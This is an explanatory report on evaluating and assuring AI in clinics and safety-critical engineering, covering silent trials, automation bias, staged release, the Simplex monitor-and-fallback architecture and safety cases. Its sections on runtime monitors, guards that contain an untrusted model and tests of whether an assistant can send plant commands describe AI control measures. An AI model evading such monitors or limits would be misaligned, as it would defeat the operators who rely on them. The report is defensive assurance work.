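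McCradden argues that models need local evaluation because many fail in real settings, and a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory for medical AI.

That would be reasonable for systems whose mistakes could seriously harm someone, but the cost varies a lot. For a message sorter, the nurses already read every message, so their decisions provide a first set of answers at no extra cost. For a tool that writes clinical notes, the hospital would have to pay clinicians to check notes that nobody will use. A small clinic might manage only a short trial, or might need to share the work with similar clinics.

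### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran an AI system silently before using it to decide which chest X-rays radiologists should read first. The system, from Annalise.ai, is a specialised product rather than a general-purpose model, but a hospital could use the same method for either.

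The system looks for 124 findings, such as a lung mass or fluid around the lungs. None of them is "cancer", so the hospitals had to choose which findings would move an X-ray up the queue. They used two sets of X-rays to compare the options:

- **Confirmed cancers:** 1,282 X-rays from patients with lung cancer, which showed how many cancers each option would catch.
- **Ordinary referrals:** 13,802 X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024, on which the system ran silently. These showed how many X-rays each option would flag.

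The silent trial alone could not have measured the share of cancers caught. If 1% of the referred patients had a visible cancer, as the researchers assumed, that was only about 138 people, and doctors might have taken months to confirm which patients had cancer.

| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Cancers caught, of 1,282 | Cancers missed | Share of ordinary X-rays flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
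| 18 high-priority findings with the strongest link to cancer | 1,164 | 118 | 10.8% |
| All 41 high-priority findings | 1,247 | 35 | 37.9% |
| 32 findings that clinicians chose with the help of the data | 1,229 | 53 | 21.6% |

The hospitals preferred the clinicians' list. Compared with using all 41 findings, it would miss 18 more cancers but flag 43% fewer X-rays. At about 230 X-rays a day, that means moving 50 to the front of the queue instead of 87. The clinicians' judgement was useful because the data contained misleading correlations. For example, arthritis of the spine was more common among the cancer patients, which the researchers attributed to those patients being about 12 years older on average.

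The hospitals included the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. They prepared it under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys health software. They used the silent trial to forecast how the reading order would change, and planned to monitor the real effects once the system was live.

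The researchers report that 99.95% of the X-rays not given priority would be free of visible cancer, but a system that flagged nothing would score 99%. The clinicians also chose their 32 findings using the same X-rays that produced the results, so Bramley and colleagues call this calibration rather than independent validation.

The study also included only cancers for which a radiologist had already reported something abnormal, so it could not show whether the system would catch cancers that radiologists overlook. It did not measure how much longer patients would wait for the other X-rays to be read. A hospital would need to know this before using the system, because some patients with cancer would be in the slower queue.

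### A language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about four years and often work without a doctor to consult. Penda built AI Consult to catch clinical officers' mistakes. The tool uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o with a prompt containing local guidelines and a few examples.

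Whenever an officer finishes part of a patient's record, the model reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can choose not to follow.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the officers at each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, so the researchers could count the warnings those officers would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

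In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. This is a substantial improvement for a model that Penda had only prompted, but about half of the visits still contained a treatment error.

The tool helped much less at first. During the first month, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as officers who could not. Penda then coached the officers, appointed a champion at each clinic and told officers how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with access, compared with 40% in the group without. Officers with access made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which may have been chance, and 13% fewer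 afterwards.

OpenAI had a large part in this study. It paid for the research, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. The ratings also have weaknesses of their own:

- The doctors judged what officers wrote, not what happened to the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been better record-keeping.
- When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement that the epilepsy researchers also used, was only 0.22 to 0.29.

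Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied patients directly in a later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in designing the trial or analysing the results.

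The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it.

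The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients recover, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes the sort of case that a trial of this size could miss. A clinical officer credited the tool with helping her find a heart problem in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

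Independent experts were also more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans in notes from officers with the tool, much as in the earlier study. They linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. On this evidence, clinics with few doctors could reasonably adopt such a tool if they watch for harm, but they should not promise that patients will recover faster.

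### When a person checks the output

Deployers often say a system is safe because a person checks its output. That is a good safeguard only if the checker has time to look properly, information that does not come from the model, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to overrule the model.

Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary work. If comparing a draft note with the recording takes five minutes, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day needs more than two hours a day for checking. A nurse who reads only the model's summary cannot notice an allergy that the summary leaves out. A trainee may not know that a dose is too high, or may know but hesitate to overrule a system that the hospital has just bought. Managers control most of these conditions, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design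 and then as one of screen design.

The value of a check depends on how the checker does on the cases that the model gets wrong:

share of urgent messages that both miss = model's miss rate × share of those misses that the checker also misses

Suppose a model misses 5% of urgent messages, and a nurse working independently would miss 20% of those. Then they both miss 5% × 20% = 1% of urgent messages. If the nurse instead accepts 80% of the model's misses because she trusts its labels, they both miss 5% × 80% = 4%. Out of 10,000 urgent messages, that is 400 missed messages instead of 100.

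Even the higher figure could be an improvement, because a nurse working alone who missed 20% of all urgent messages would miss 2,000 of the 10,000. But a hospital that approved the system expecting it to miss 1% would face four times the risk it had accepted.

The nurse may miss more than expected partly because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave 13 family doctors 260 simulated consultations about difficult cases. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses as the doctor talked to the patient. In the others, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor didn't see its suggestions.

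Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. But when its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw the suggestion put the same wrong diagnosis first 56% of the time, and doctors who could not see it did so 39% of the time. A hospital that assumed the doctors' errors were independent of the model's would therefore have been too optimistic, even if the doctors had ignored the assistant.

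The other 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This experiment is weak evidence, since a gap that large could be due to chance. The comparison may also favour the assistant, because the doctors without it could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for its maker.

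Other experiments have found larger effects. The safety report describes one in which 2,784 people reviewed labels they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

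The mammogram experiment did not involve a language model, and the suggestions in it were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A more accurate system would mislead people less often, but it might make them less watchful. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 drafts, a doctor who checks 20 drafts a day will get one with such a mistake about every 50 working days.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to review 1,469 records from real consultations that used an earlier version of Penda's tool, which clinical officers had to open themselves. The reviewers judged that 115 of the tool's answers (7.8%) contained harmful advice. Officers appeared to adopt that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. The officers' check therefore failed,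 at least in part, in more than half of these cases, though some officers may have reached the same view independently. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm. The tool also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases.

Expert reviewers can disagree about which answers are dangerous, even when they have time to think. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own team had earlier audited 100 answers from the same version of the tool and found none unsafe among the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, or the answers had changed in the meantime.

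Checkers can also trust a model too little. In the later randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. But the officers fully followed only 195 warnings and ignored 232. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. For this tool, persuading officers to accept good advice may have mattered more than teaching them to reject bad advice.

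These aims can conflict. When Penda ranked its officers by how many red warnings they left unresolved, it counted a sensible decision to ignore a bad warning as a failure. Most of the warnings were good, so the ranking probably helped overall, but it could also have taught officers to accept the bad ones. A clinic that uses such a measure should also review a sample of ignored warnings and give officers credit when they were right.

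Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's content into their notes. That is encouraging, but a doctor who does not usually copy a chatbot could still miss one of its rare mistakes.

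A hospital can measure the problem among its own staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains one method, counting how often people change a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. The hospital could ask nurses to label practice messages, then show them the model's labels and let them revise their answers. Some of the model's labels would have to be wrong, so the exercise should not use messages still waiting for a reply.

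Asking people to record their own view first may also help in real work. It takes time, so it best suits the few decisions where a mistake would be most dangerous. Adding an explanation to each output is less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

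### What a silent trial cannot show

Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether people will trust it too much, ignore it or get tired of its warnings, or whether the work will slow down. Penda had to watch officers use the tool to find out that some typed up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so even good advice came too late to be much use.

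People may also change the model's inputs once they can see its answers, as Penda's officers did when they began writing longer notes. A silent trial on the earlier notes would not have tested the model on the longer ones. Systems that take actions are even harder to test silently. If an assistant would normally order a laboratory test, the hospital has to block and record the order, so it cannot see what the assistant would have done with the result.

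Hiding the output can also allow harm to patients. In the 2025 study at Penda, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have access to the tool. The tool had raised several red warnings in shadow mode, and reviewers thought that acting on them might have prevented the death. Nobody could have known beforehand that those warnings were right, and many others would have been unnecessary. Still, a team planning a silent trial should decide whether an independent clinician will review the most serious warnings as they appear, and when the evidence will be good enough to stop hiding them.

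### Staged release

A deployer can limit the harm from problems that appear only in use by releasing a system gradually. At each stage, more people rely on the system, and the deployer sets the conditions for continuing before the stage begins. For a message sorter, the plan might be:

| Stage | What nurses do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Work as usual without seeing the labels | The sorter meets its limits for misses and false alarms |
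| One clinic | See the labels but still read every message within an hour | Nurses notice most of the sorter's misses, and replies are no slower |
| Five of ten clinics, chosen at random | Read flagged messages first and the rest by the end of the day | Urgent messages get faster replies than at the other five clinics, with no increase in serious delays |
| All ten clinics | The same | Misses in a monthly random sample of routine messages stay within the limit |

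Nurses at the first clinic should keep reading every message promptly so the hospital can find the sorter's misses. Once they leave some messages until later, the hospital may discover a miss only when a patient gets worse. Choosing the next five clinics at random takes little effort and gives the hospital a fair comparison, as random selection did for Penda when it gave its tool to half of its officers.

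The plan also needs rules for stopping. Suppose the hospital will accept a miss rate of 1% and decides to pause the trial if the sorter misses seven or more of the first 300 urgent messages. A sorter with a true miss rate of 1% would miss three on average and have about a 3% chance of causing a pause, compared with about 80% for a sorter with a true miss rate of 3%. A lower threshold would catch more bad sorters but also interrupt more good ones. Whatever the count, the hospital should pause at once if a missed message leads to serious harm.

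The hospital should settle these numbers before anyone sees the results. By the time the seventh miss appears, the hospital will have paid for the sorter and some nurses will like it, so people will be tempted to decide that two of the misses do not count. For the same reason, the person who can order a pause should preferably not be responsible for the project's success.

Penda's randomised trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. This is a good model for a large deployment. But the researchers acknowledge that they had not decided in advance how to judge whether the tool was safe, which left them uncertain about rare harms. A small clinic could do without a board if it wrote down its limits and asked a doctor from another clinic to review the misses each month.

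## Limiting the model and arguing that the system is safe

Even after thorough testing and a staged release, a deployer may not know that a general-purpose model will never give a dangerous answer. Engineers therefore often design the rest of the system so that a dangerous answer does no harm. The deployer then has to show that the whole system is safe, which may be possible even if nobody can show that the model itself is safe.

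### Safety without trusting the model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways to make AI-based systems safe. Developers can try to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and adjustment, or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the second approach because nobody understands a learned model well enough to predict what it will do in every situation.

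In a separate criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks, Bloomfield and Rushby compared reducing risk by adjusting the model to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The comparison is a little harsh, because fine-tuning can make errors rarer, and they accept that many systems need both approaches. But if the model is the only safeguard, nothing stops the errors it still makes.

Understanding a component also reduces the testing it needs. If a component has run for some time without failing, that record alone gives only an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the component will probably run for another ten times as long. A team that needs 100,000 safe hours could therefore test for 10,000 hours, which takes about three weeks with 20 copies running.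 Engineers can reach that confidence by studying a short program, but not by studying the billions of numbers in a language model.

### The order of risk controls

People often call any limit on an AI model a guardrail. In a paper introduced by University of York's *New white paper* (2024), the university's safety specialists ask whether this idea is too simple and draw on safety engineering for more specific controls. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that safety engineers first try to remove a hazard and, if they cannot, try to reduce the harm it could do. For an AI model, that principle suggests removing the hazard, restricting the output, checking the output, and warning the user, in that order of preference.

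Suppose a water company wants a language model to help control-room operators respond to alarms, and one hazard is that the model recommends the wrong dose of chlorine. In this invented case, the company could:

1. Remove the hazard by keeping the assistant away from questions about dosing and giving it no connection to the pumps.
2. Restrict the output by letting the assistant choose only from approved procedures, instead of writing its own instructions.
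3. Check the output with software that compares every number with the procedure and withholds the answer if they differ.
4. Warn the operator, with a notice on the screen, to confirm the dose.

The first control works whatever the model writes, while the last depends on a busy person reading a notice they have seen hundreds of times. A company may be tempted to start with a notice because it is the cheapest control. But removing the hazard by barring the assistant from discussing doses makes it less useful. If operators already make dosing mistakes that the assistant could catch, the company may do better to restrict and check its answers about doses than to ban them.

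### The Simplex architecture

When engineers can express a machine's safe limits in numbers, they can build the checks and restrictions into its controls. A well-known way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and which engineers have since applied to aircraft and spacecraft. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a monitor, and a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. They work together like this:

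1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the monitor blocks the action or hands control to the fallback.

The fallback does not have to finish the job; it might only brake a car, or make a drone hover and land. But the monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit, while the fallback can still succeed.

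### A drone beside a public road

Suppose the water company also inspects its dam with a drone. A language model turns an engineer's request into a flight path, and the drone must never fly over the public road beside the site. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar example, an unmanned aircraft kept inside a "geofence", or virtual boundary. Conventional navigation software can locate the aircraft, so the monitor needs no AI.

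The company's fallback brakes, hovers and then lands. It has to start braking at least this far from the boundary:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the drone's top speed, t is the longest delay before braking starts, a is the braking rate and e is the largest error in the measured position. With a top speed of 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and a position error of 3 metres, the distance is 5 + 20 + 3 = 28 metres. The monitor therefore switches control to the fallback whenever the drone comes within 28 metres of the boundary, whether the cause is a misheard request, a landmark that doesn't exist or a malicious instruction.

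The proof depends on those four numbers being right. If a strong tailwind halved the braking rate, the drone would need 48 metres and could end up 20 metres past the boundary. The company could ban flights in strong wind or limit the drone to 5 metres per second, so that it would need only 15.5 metres even with the weaker braking. The fence also addresses only the hazard of the drone crossing the boundary, so it does not protect a worker standing on the dam, inside the boundary.

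*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes another advantage of this design. The safety argument is meant to depend on the monitor and the fallback, so a company could replace the model without repeating the argument. However, the paper reports that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this requires.

A new model could make the system less safe even if the fallback stays the same. Suppose the old model tried to cross the boundary on 1 flight in 100, and the fallback fails on 1 attempt in 10,000. The drone would cross once in a million flights. If a new model tried to cross on 1 flight in 10, the drone would cross once in 100,000 flights. The new model might also fly closer to the dam wall, where satellite navigation is less accurate, so the 3-metre allowance might be too small. The company can leave the model unproven, but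 whenever the model changes, it still has to measure how often the monitor steps in and check assumptions such as the 3-metre allowance.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, build on Simplex to propose a broader design for vehicles, drones and robots, called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Three kinds of work before deployment support a Simplex system that operates afterwards:

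- **Architecture:** Engineers convert the model's output into explicit objects, positions and units that other software can check. For the dam drone, this would mean a list of coordinates instead of a phrase such as "along the wall".
- **Testing:** Engineers look for the conditions in which the system fails and use the results to set thresholds, such as the allowance for position error.
- **Verification:** Engineers prove properties of the parts that are simple enough, such as the braking rule, and turn these properties into monitors and limits.

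Once the machine is running, the model keeps its capability but may control the machine only under certain conditions. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting that control. A shield rejects or changes a single action, such as a waypoint beyond the fence, and leaves the model in control. Switching transfers control to the fallback and suits more serious problems, such as losing the navigation signal.

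The stack is a research agenda, and its designers describe several unsolved problems. Someone has to turn a requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" into exact conditions before software can enforce it. The explicit description of the world can also be wrong. If the software that interprets the camera misses a pedestrian, a correct proof about the remaining objects will not protect that person. A threshold that comes from testing is still an estimate, even when a proven monitor uses it.

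### Guards that need AI

The drone's monitor needs only a position, but a self-driving car's monitor has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that engineers can fully assure from guards that themselves depend on AI.

They illustrate the problem with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never established where she was heading. A monitor that relied on the same software would have had the same muddled information.

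A conventional emergency brake can avoid some of this difficulty by reacting to any large object ahead. But it may brake hard for a cardboard box, and it cannot prevent every kind of collision. Nuclear plants handle a similar trade-off with three layers. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits without stopping it, and a third, highly assured system shuts it down. The middle layer makes emergency shutdowns rare, so operators can tolerate a crude but dependable shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same for cars, with a cautious AI system between the main driving software and the emergency brake.

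Sometimes a designer can change the task instead. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, would not need to recognise cyclists in traffic. Removing the hazard in this way may cost less than spending years on a better safeguard against it.

### Advice in free text

The water company's control-room assistant has no equivalent of a fence. Suppose an alarm reports cloudy water leaving filter 3, and the assistant writes that the sensor is probably faulty and the operator can carry on. This is good advice if the sensor is faulty, but if the filter has failed, following it could send contaminated water to customers. No formula applied to the assistant's sentence can distinguish these cases, because the right answer depends on the condition of the filter.

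Software can still check parts of the answer, such as whether the quoted reading matches the plant's records and whether the procedure is up to date. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend independent checks for outputs such as plans, schedules and computer code, because then it does not matter how the model produced them. The shipping company's program for recalculating the clearance under a keel is one such check. But these checks cover only what someone has turned into a rule, so the program would approve a route that was deep enough even if it crossed a busy fishing ground at night.

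A deployer can check more of the output by restricting its form. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that give industrial advice, the model has to propose an action as a structured record. A separate evaluator then decides whether the action is eligible and, if it is not, reports the first check the action failed. The control-room assistant could similarly fill in fields for the equipment, the suspected fault and the procedure instead of writing a paragraph. Checking these entries would catch a non-existent filter or an out-of-date procedure, though a wrong diagnosis could still pass. ADMITBench is an evaluation tool and does not offer the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

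The company could have a second language model judge the advice, but that model would make mistakes too. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, built an observer model that checks a conversational model's replies against written rules, then filters, regenerates or redirects them. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They do not claim absolute guarantees, because the system can misjudge the situation and a rule such as "be empathetic" is hard to turn into a test.

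Ramnauth and colleagues point out that harm can also build up over a conversation in which every reply looks acceptable. For example, the assistant might plausibly explain away each of five alarms in an hour when all five came from one failing pump. A guard that checked one reply at a time would miss the pattern.

Models that carry out several steps with tools can also fail by ignoring instructions or getting stuck in faulty sequences of actions. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods such as Simplex to these failures as an open question.

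An assistant that gives advice also has no fallback as simple as hovering. The company could hide a doubtful answer and show the operator the original alarms and written procedures. That would be safe only while the company still had enough operators who could manage a serious fault without the assistant.

### Safety cases

No single proof or test is enough to show that a system like the control-room assistant is safe, so the company has to combine several kinds of evidence. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument like the one the Greater Manchester hospitals prepared for their X-ray system.

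*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale site. The offshore oil and rail industries took them up after major accidents, and the construction industry began using them for high-rise homes after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and leaves the organisation to show how it will meet that goal. This suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

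A safety case has four main ingredients:

- A **claim** is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant cannot change any setting in the plant".
- **Evidence** is something that establishes a fact, such as the result of a test or an inspection.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The **context** sets out the system, the use and the conditions that the claim covers.

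People often leave out the argument that explains why the evidence supports the safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this gap in a published framework for safety cases about advanced AI, which goes directly from the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack to the evidence. A water company would make the same mistake if it wrote "the assistant is safe" and attached a test score of 98%. It would still have to explain why the test questions resemble its alarms and why wrong answers on the other 2% would do no harm.

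### A sketch for a control room

Here is a short constructed safety case for the water company's assistant. A real one would be much longer.

**Main claim:** Using the assistant does not make it more likely that the plant will supply unsafe water.

The safety argument applies to one named plant, one fixed version of the model and its prompt, and trained operators. The assistant can read alarms and procedures. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stay in place.

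The assistant could contribute to unsafe water by acting on the plant, interfering with its protection, misleading an operator, or changing after approval. In its safety argument, the company therefore makes a claim about each of these.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant cannot change any setting in the plant. | An inspection of its connections, and failed attempts by testers to send commands through it |
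| Alarms and shutdowns work whatever the assistant does. | Tests with the assistant switched off, overloaded and producing false advice |
| Operators rarely act on dangerous advice. | Simulator exercises in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong |
| The approved version is the one in use. | Version records, a block on automatic updates, and results from retesting after each change |

The first two claims are similar to those made in ordinary engineering, and the company could support them strongly without knowing how the model works. The claim about operators is much harder to support. Even if operators rejected the wrong advice in all 60 simulator exercises, they could still follow such advice about 5% of the time. The company would have to combine that figure with how often the assistant gives dangerous advice and how often the automatic protection would fail to prevent the harm.

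Setting out the case this way also helps the company decide where to spend money. If it cannot show that operators will notice bad advice, it could restrict the assistant to finding procedures instead of running more general test questions.

### Criticisms of safety cases

A safety case can turn into paperwork that nobody uses to make a decision. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also concede there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works; organisations have adopted the method because it seems sensible.

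The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They think his criticism applies to much recent work on advanced AI, in which developers build a model first and then argue that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it did not crash in tests.

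A company that buys a finished model cannot fully follow this advice, because it had no part in the model's development, but it can still start its safety case before it chooses a model. If the water company had drafted the claims above first, it would have known to reject any product that needs permission to change plant settings.

Confirmation bias is a further danger, since a team that sets out to argue that its system is safe will tend to notice the evidence in favour. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept this concern. They propose searching systematically for "defeaters", reasons why part of the argument might be wrong, and recording each one with the response to it. Reviewers can go further and build a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

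A reviewer of the control-room case might propose as a defeater that operators may stop reading the original alarms after a year with the assistant, so the simulator results from the first month would no longer apply. The company could repeat the simulator exercises every six months or hold regular shifts without the assistant. If it did neither, it would have to withdraw or weaken its claim about operators.

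Recording and answering defeaters works well against honest overconfidence, but less well against an organisation that only wants approval, which could record 20 trivial defeaters and answer them all. The method works best when the reviewers are independent and can stop the project, which depends more on managers than on the form of the argument.

Reviewers also have to judge how much confidence a whole argument deserves when some of its parts are doubtful. If a main claim needs four independent supporting claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a way to calculate confidence in the whole argument. The result still depends on the confidence assigned to each part, so a biased team could enter figures that are too high.

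Abandoning safety cases would not remove these problems. A company that has test results but no written argument still has to decide whether to use the system, and its reasoning will be harder for others to challenge.

### Arguments for general-purpose models

Two methods from the University of York differ in how much they require a deployer to know about the model. The older one, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is for models that developers train for a particular purpose, such as spotting pedestrians. Its users have to justify the safety requirements, training data, test data and performance measures. A team that collected its own data can do this. The water company could follow the parts about requirements and testing, but it could not justify training data it had never seen.

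The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") covers a wider range of systems. Habli and colleagues combine four arguments in it:

- an ethical argument, which weighs safety against concerns such as privacy and fairness
- a system argument, which covers hazards and controls in the place where people use the AI
- an argument for any purpose-specific model, which can follow AMLAS
- an argument for any general-purpose model, which covers its capabilities and safeguards and draws on evaluations, audits and red teaming.

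The water company knows the plant, so it could write the system argument itself, but it would depend on the supplier for much of the evidence needed for the argument about the general-purpose model. The BIG argument gives that evidence a place in the safety case but does not help the company obtain it.

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues consider engineers who have to use a closed model, which the supplier runs without publishing its weights. They start from the BIG argument and set out the open problems these engineers face, both in the model and in the place where it is used. They warn that the way such models are developed may be too complex for established methods, which were designed for one setting at a time. AMLAS is still the better guide for a company that trains its own fault detector, but a company that uses a supplier's closed model has to start by identifying what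 it cannot find out about the model.

### Missing evidence from suppliers

*Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele et al., 2026), a paper for the engineering safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, reviewed 333 sources on AI in infrastructure and its effects on workers and the environment. It concluded that the secrecy of AI supply chains is a structural barrier to safety. Organisations that buy AI tools often lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment.

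Three gaps in what the supplier discloses would matter most to the water company. Without details of the training data, the company cannot tell whether the model has learned from plants like its own, or has already seen the questions in a published test. Without the supplier's internal test results, it may spend months discovering a weakness that the supplier already knew about. Without notice of updates, it cannot support the claim that the approved version is still in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a system stays the same after approval, whereas the supplier of a language model may change it in ways the deployer does not control.

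*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers supply the kind of safety documents that come with components in other industries. A developer would state the conditions under which its safety claims hold, what the buyer has to do, and how reliable the model is. Each claim would apply to an identified version of the model. The railway industry has similar rules, and so does the car industry for a "safety element out of context".

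Customers may be able to get some of this by refusing to buy without it. Coldicutt and colleagues see purchasing power as an important way to improve safety. It would work better for a national health service than for one small water company, though several small companies could jointly ask the same questions.

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help attackers. A supplier could partly address these concerns by showing the results to an independent assessor or to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

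Disclosure would also help less than it does for a conventional component. A valve manufacturer can explain why its valve will hold at a given pressure, but an AI supplier has no comparable explanation of why its model will read an alarm correctly. Even with the complete training data, the water company would still need to test the assistant on its own alarms. The company would gain more from a fixed version, early notice of changes and a candid list of known failures. A supplier could provide all of these without fully understanding the model.

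### Choosing a narrower model

A deployer can avoid some of these gaps by choosing narrow AI or a small model. Coldicutt and colleagues suggest that these may be easier to assure, because the breadth of general-purpose systems makes it harder to check their quality for a narrow, safety-critical use. They present this as a direction for research and do not report a comparison.

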